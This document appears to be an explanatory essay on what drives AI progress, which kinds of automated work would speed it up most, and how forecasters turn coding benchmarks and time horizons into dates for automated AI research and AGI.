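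Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is that software becomes about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He finds this hard to reconcile with how little model designs seem to have changed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years later, so at that rate it should have been about a million times as efficient.

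Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data is the main cause of algorithmic progress. Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to training data that closely matches the skills people test. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power.

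*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At the largest computing budget, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying the two gains would give 44, so they seem to overlap.

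The experiment used very small models and fairly easy tests. Large models may depend less on careful data selection because they have room to learn from almost everything. Much of the research on methods was also meant to make large training runs possible, and experiments on small models can't measure that benefit.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give more weight to computing power in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They start from an estimate that algorithms made initial training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations on small models and reviewed other studies, but could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as computing power grows. In Ho's summary of their results, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older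 design at one computing budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times larger. Extrapolated to the largest training runs, the gain exceeds 20,000 times.

Most of that gain comes from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. So progress that looked like a stream of new ideas may have come largely from companies buying more chips and getting more out of ideas they already had. But the calculation extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the trend may not hold that far. Gundlach later estimated in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed, improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

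If better data produced most of the gains, the people who write, collect and filter data matter more than those who invent algorithms. If most came from growing scale, much depends on whoever pays for chips and data centers. Ho thinks both were important. He points out that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. This evidence is mainly about initial training, but many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning.

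### Work inside AI companies

Choosing experiments well matters so much because experiments use most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% went to final training runs. Choosing better experiments would therefore make better use of most of that computing power. In the earlier examples from the AI Futures Model, replacing typical research taste with the best sped up research far more than a tenfold increase in coding labor did.

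Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher can fail at tens of projects a year and still succeed by producing one seminal work every few years. He knows a top AI researcher who probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview. If he's right, an AI that improved the average experiment but never had an excellent idea would speed up research less than its average performance suggests. It could partly compensate by trying far more ideas, as long as each trial took few resources. Models still choose experiments poorly unless people give them a score to improve, so choosing experiments may be one of the last parts of research that AI takes over.

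Automating the production of training data and environments could speed up progress almost as quickly, because each new environment lets the next model practice something earlier models couldn't. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Ryan Greenblatt has observed that automated researchers could probably have found many past improvements in data by training models on different selections and keeping whichever worked best. Ho wonders whether building better environments could be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

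Some of this work will run out, though. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering data for initial training gives a one-time boost, since the internet contains only so much useful text, whereas companies might keep producing new environments. Getting other data depends on people's cooperation. Mint expects, for example, that AI will be unable for some time to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized.

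Performance engineering, making programs run faster or on fewer chips, is easier to automate because an AI can time the result. Mint reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to save 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power and sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. Andrej Karpathy spent months reducing the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. An AI agent then cut it to one hour and 39 minutes in a week, while he "didn't touch anything". These gains come quickly, but gains of a few percent add little to software that already improves several-fold a year, and the low ceilings described above limit how long they can continue.

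The importance of evaluating models is harder to judge. Running existing tests automatically would save some staff time and perhaps little else. But inventing better tests could matter a great deal, because bad tests can mislead researchers and because companies can more easily train models in skills they can measure. If a company could grade legal advice as cheaply and reliably as it can test a program, it could have models practice giving it millions of times.

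### Chips, data centers and power

Automating chip research would create another feedback loop, in which better AI designs better chips and those chips train better AI. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* cites an argument by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill that this loop and automated software research could together make progress accelerate. The chip loop would take much longer to affect progress, because factories must first produce each new design in large numbers.

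Recent growth in computing power has also depended heavily on making more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful, so most of the growth came from shipping more chips. These figures cover one supplier over one quarter, and better designs could contribute more over several years.

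Most of the work of building data centers and power plants is physical. AI could plan sites and write permit applications, but people would still have to lay the cables and persuade local residents. In the United States, developers canceled at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI expects no data center to have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027 (from a set of updates that includes *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Automating all the paperwork immediately would probably not bring that date forward much.

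### How coding products pay for chips

AI companies need money for data centers, and they earn more and more of it by selling their models to other businesses. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. It suggests that growth may have jumped in 2026 because coding agents became good enough for many more customers around the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Companies can spend this revenue on computing power to build better models, which then bring in more revenue.

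Coding automation could speed up AI progress through sales as well as research. A bank that pays for a coding agent helps fund the chips for the next model, even if the agent never works on AI.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises revenue by more than about 15%, which happens to be the threshold for research productivity too. This assumes that spending on training compute rises in proportion to revenue, and it ignores the value of customers' data. Revenue seems to have grown fast enough. It rose about 16-fold from the start of 2025 to August 2026, and Claude models gained at least 16 points over roughly the same period, so revenue grew by up to 19% per point.

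But much of that growth probably came from customers discovering what models could already do. You and Bye think revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that part of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, as its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. Investors still provide much of the money AI companies spend, so a company's chip purchases can grow faster or slower than its revenue. The growth also can't continue for long. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

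### Broad automation or automated research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating ordinary work will matter more than automating research. US labor productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute only about a fifth of that to research and development. About half came from more and better equipment. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so there is much more for AI to automate.

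These figures are about economic growth, so they can't show what makes AI itself improve. Erdil and Barnett's argument about computing power is more relevant. They note that experimental compute and software efficiency in AI have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on running more experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if labor and compute were no easier to substitute for each other than that in AI research, an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips would end before software efficiency had risen tenfold. Further progress would then require more chips, and AI could help supply them only if businesses throughout the supply chain used it.

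They also expect AI to take over most ordinary jobs before research, because research takes such a wide range of skills. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Such physical tasks are a good reason to expect medical research to be automated slowly, but this reason applies less to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers.

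*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI research may be one of the first kinds of computer work to be automated. If the first capable AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them to replace the best-paid people, and AI researchers are very well paid. Research also tolerates mistakes, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. The reply considers it more likely than not that automated AI research will be the main driver of explosive growth, but acknowledges that Erdil and Barnett have thought about the question much more.

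Automating AI research also requires AI to master far fewer kinds of work than automating the whole economy does. A company could immediately put automated researchers to work on the chips it already has. Broad automation requires thousands of other employers to reorganize, and then years of construction to turn the proceeds into more computing power.

How long that head start would last depends on whether past gains required larger training runs. If most did, automated research would produce a growth spurt, and further gains would then have to wait for new chips. Ho leans toward this view but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated AI research would improve software efficiency by five orders of magnitude in a year, which would be far too fast for the economic loop to matter.

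### A tentative ranking

The table ranks each kind of knowledge work by how much faster AI would probably improve over the next one or ten years if AI took over only that kind of work.

| Kind of work | Rank over one year | Rank over ten years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | 1 | 2 | Makes better use of most research compute, but may eventually need larger training runs |
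| Making training data and environments | 2 | 4 | Adds skills quickly, but the rest may need feedback from real customers |
| Performance engineering | 3 | 7 | Frees up chips at once, but has low ceilings |
| Evaluating models | 4 | 5 | Lets companies train for more skills, if the tests are good |
| Ordinary work across the economy | 5 | 1 | Pays for chips and generates data, but only after a delay |
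| Planning data centers and power supply | 6 | 6 | Shortens only a small part of a mostly physical job |
| Designing chips | 7 | 3 | Does nothing until factories make the chips, but gains build up over several generations |

These rankings are judgments based on weak evidence, and neighboring ranks could easily be reversed. According to Globaia, even METR changed its view of Anthropic's bottlenecks several times during its assessment of the company, and may have missed some. Data centers rank low only because the table leaves out physical work. They would rank much higher over ten years if robots could also build them.

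The order of the top two kinds of work in the ten-year column depends on how much AI progress needs ever more computing power. If automated researchers could keep finding large improvements using existing chips, choosing experiments would rank first over both periods. If they couldn't, the work that pays for new chips would matter more.

Coding agents help most directly with performance engineering and building environments, which both rank lower in importance to AI progress over ten years than over one. Over ten years, coding may contribute more to AI progress through the revenue it brings in than through the code AI companies use themselves.

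## How do forecasters turn coding progress into dates for AGI?

Forecasts that start from coding usually reach AGI in four steps, each with its own assumption.

1. Models' time horizons keep growing at roughly the recent rate. This assumes that the trend will last and that it holds for work less tidy than METR's tasks.
2. Once horizons are long enough, a company has an automated coder. This assumes that some particular horizon is equivalent to doing a software engineer's whole job.
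3. The automated coder leads to a superhuman AI researcher. This assumes that research taste improves too, and that a shortage of experimental compute doesn't cancel the gains.
4. The superhuman researcher leads to AGI. This assumes that its improvements extend to work that AI companies can't easily test.

The AI Futures Project calls its last milestone top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. To qualify, an AI must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a demanding definition of AGI.

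### From a time horizon to an automated coder

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Its 80% horizon would have been about 2.4 hours if it was a fifth as long. If an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 9.7 times. At four months per doubling, it would reach that length in May 2029. If the requirement is three working years and each doubling takes 5.5 months, the date is April 2031.

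Those two changes were the main ones in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder (the date by which he thinks one is as likely as not to exist) from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised series showed faster growth than the original, and new models had kept up with the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, based on his favorable impression of Opus 4.6 rather than a measurement. In the rough calculation above, that cut brings the date forward by about six months.

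Both forecasters' dates are earlier than a steady trend would give, partly because they think doublings may get quicker. The first date above would move from May 2029 to April 2028 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and to March 2031 if each took 10% more. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, found that changing the setting for how doubling times change in the AI Futures Model could move its date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049 (METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*). Forecasters can't tell from past horizons which setting is right, because slightly different curves fit those horizons about equally well.

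By August, the AI Futures Project had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed the excess doubles every five months, and required an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, would move the date to spring 2030.

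A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the settings for all of them, and the project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift estimates. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

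The project also checks events against its *AI 2027* scenario. In April it judged that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August 70% to 90% as fast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. A critic on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, and that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A member of the project replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's projections. Revenue is a better sign of real use than benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much faster the companies' own engineers work.

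### Newman's objections to the countdown

METR's original paper projected that within about five years models would complete half of the software tasks that take people a month. Many readers took this as a date for AGI. In 2025, Steve Newman objected that the paper covered only software and reasoning tasks with clear success criteria, and that its measure of human time made the models look better than they were.

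METR had timed skilled contractors who were new to each project. When they repeated tasks that METR's staff had already done, they took 5 to 18 times as long. A 50-minute task for a contractor might therefore take an experienced insider only 3 to 10 minutes. Newman also considered a 50% success rate far short of mastery, and horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long. If insiders are ten times as fast as newcomers, the two corrections together make a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. At the paper's long-term rate of seven months per doubling, they push the projected date back by more than three years. After also allowing for messier tasks and work outside software, he expected AI to take at least ten years to reach human level across a broad range of tasks.

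One reader replied that the correction for inexperience should shrink as tasks get longer. A newcomer may need an hour to understand a project before making a ten-minute change, but learning enough for a month-long task might take only another month, or perhaps five in an unusually difficult field. A twofold correction sets a forecast back by one doubling, while a tenfold correction sets it back by more than three. Newman agreed that the gap should shrink, but wasn't sure that forecasters should ignore it. He noted that if insiders also have less of an advantage on longer tasks, models' measured progress might look even faster after the correction.

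Newman had also written that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The same reader disagreed, because AI that completed month-long software projects would make AGI within a few years much more plausible. Anyone who would expect AGI later if the trend were slower also has to expect it sooner if the trend is faster. Another reader doubted that month-long benchmark tasks resembled the work of an intern, who has to talk to colleagues and find out things the instructions leave out.

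Horizons have since doubled faster than every seven months, the rate Newman used. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a working month by about May 2027, roughly three years earlier than the paper's projection. His estimate of the delay therefore looks too long. His objection to the choice of tasks has held up better, because a faster trend on tidy software tasks doesn't make those tasks more like other work.

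### Forecasts for automated research

Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In his March 2026 post for Redwood Research, he explained that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and that agents had completed huge software projects when they could easily check their work. He took this as evidence about AI's general ability and about how much reinforcement learning can achieve. He also expected a large increase in training compute that year.

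Greenblatt didn't assume that judgment would keep pace with coding. He suspects that models acquire taste mainly from initial training or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and he thinks initial training improves perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. These views are probably why his other dates remained fairly distant. His median for when a leading AI company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to 2020's AI was early 2031. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later.

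The gap between those medians is longer than the typical delay between the milestones. Greenblatt expects the second milestone to follow the first by only about 1.75 years, provided that the first arrives before 2035. But each step has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later medians further back.

Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and 30% by the end of 2027. His case relies more directly on coding, starting with SWE-bench and METR's time horizons and then adding tests of research engineering. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve a small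 model by further training, the best agents' models scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, while those trained by human experts scored 51%.

Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. He argues that automation could extend to research because the field advances mostly through unglamorous work, such as making a system larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. If he is right, models may not need brilliant ideas. However, he doesn't expect automated research in 2027, because he thinks it needs some creativity that models haven't yet clearly shown. He also says that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, current methods probably have a fundamental deficiency.

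### METR's simpler model

Kwa wanted a forecast that didn't depend on time horizons. His February 2026 model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, *f*:

f = 1 / (1 + (E_h/(C·S))^v)

C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C·S is the effective compute behind the best AI. E_h is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. When AI can automate a fraction f of the tasks, human researchers concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their effective labor by 1/(1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. This makes S grow faster.

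Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, those rates multiply effective compute by thirteen each year. If *f* starts at 37.5% and *v* is in the middle of his range, *f* reaches 99% when effective compute has grown about two-million-fold, which would happen in late 2031 if growth stayed steady. In the full model, growth speeds up as research becomes automated, but improvements also become harder to find and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The model's median date is 2032.

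The model deliberately leaves out several things that could bring the date forward. In it, AI never automates the last fraction of research. The model also doesn't use time horizons or a separate term for research taste. Kwa sees early taste as continuous with the planning involved in coding, and he ignores the superhuman taste that speeds up the later stages of the AI Futures Model.

This simplifies the model, but it also hides the possibility that the rest of research won't follow coding. A company might reach an *f* of 50% mainly by automating programming. The formula then assumes that more effective compute will also automate choosing experiments, at a rate based on informed guesses. If AI's skill at choosing experiments improves more slowly than that, 99% automation could come much later than 2032.

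### The revisions of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, led to the largest forecast revisions of the year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

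If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave an effect that large less than a 4% chance of occurring by November. All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been around 2030. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the full model, restricted to simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

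These forecasts depend less on coding than the earlier ones because they start from an estimate of how fast a company's models are improving, but that estimate has the same weakness. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

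The acceleration is also much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that the only change was a single jump at Mythos. He adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says he thinks some forecasters are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

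In August, a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that years of coding progress had not brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts much closer together. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was then less than two and a half years away. One of the forecasters conceded that the gap in years had stayed about the same. In November, the two agreed on 2027 as the date for the superhuman researcher, mainly because of evidence about the speed of AI research.

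### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Other forecasts seem to have responded much less to coding. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the expected date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, moved later even though AI coding advanced quickly. That question requires a single system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the math section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. None of these is a programming task, so a forecaster could be very impressed by coding agents and still see little reason to expect someone to build and test such a system sooner.

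The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
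|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by end of 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | Model that can train its successor without people | About 60% by end of 2028 |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | Median of 2032 |
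| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined above | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the use of different milestones. Kwa's and Clark's dates cover AI research alone, so neither conflicts with a later date for AGI. In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while the other forecasters may be allowing for regulation or a voluntary pause.

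Definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts, though. The project expects TED-AI about two decades earlier, even though TED-AI has to match top experts, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Some of the gap may exist because the institute surveyed its experts before METR's report. But a gap that large probably also reflects disagreement about the last two steps, from automated coding to automated research and from there to all other work.

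### How much a coding milestone should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years. A new model then passes a difficult coding test. The forecaster believes that this had a 90% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability that AGI is near is

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 33%

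Now suppose that the model instead succeeds at a set of open-ended projects, for which it had to choose the goals and recognize its own failures. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if AGI is near but only a 10% chance if it isn't. The new probability is

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 67%

The coding result changes the forecast much less because it was likely either way. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is 1.5 for the coding test and 6 for the projects. These numbers are invented, and someone who believes that good programming requires general intelligence would choose a higher ratio for the coding test.

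Failing the coding test would have changed the forecast more than passing it, cutting the forecaster's probability from 25% to about 8%. The forecaster had given the model a 67.5% chance of passing, so the original 25% already included most of the effect of a pass. The reader who disagreed with Newman applied the same principle. If slow progress is a reason for later dates, fast progress is a reason for earlier ones, but the change should be small when forecasters expected the progress.

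The AI Futures Project's forecasters try to follow this rule. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August dates, one of them said it hadn't, because their forecasting model already accounts for more powerful AI arriving every few months. The April revision was larger because coding had improved faster than they expected.

Counting the same progress several times can also make coding evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the forecaster treats a SWE-bench score, a longer time horizon, a rise in the share of AI-written code and two other coding results as five independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5. The probability that AGI is near then rises from 25% to 72%, more than after the success at open-ended projects. But one improvement in coding ability could have produced all five results, in which case the probability should stay close to 33%.
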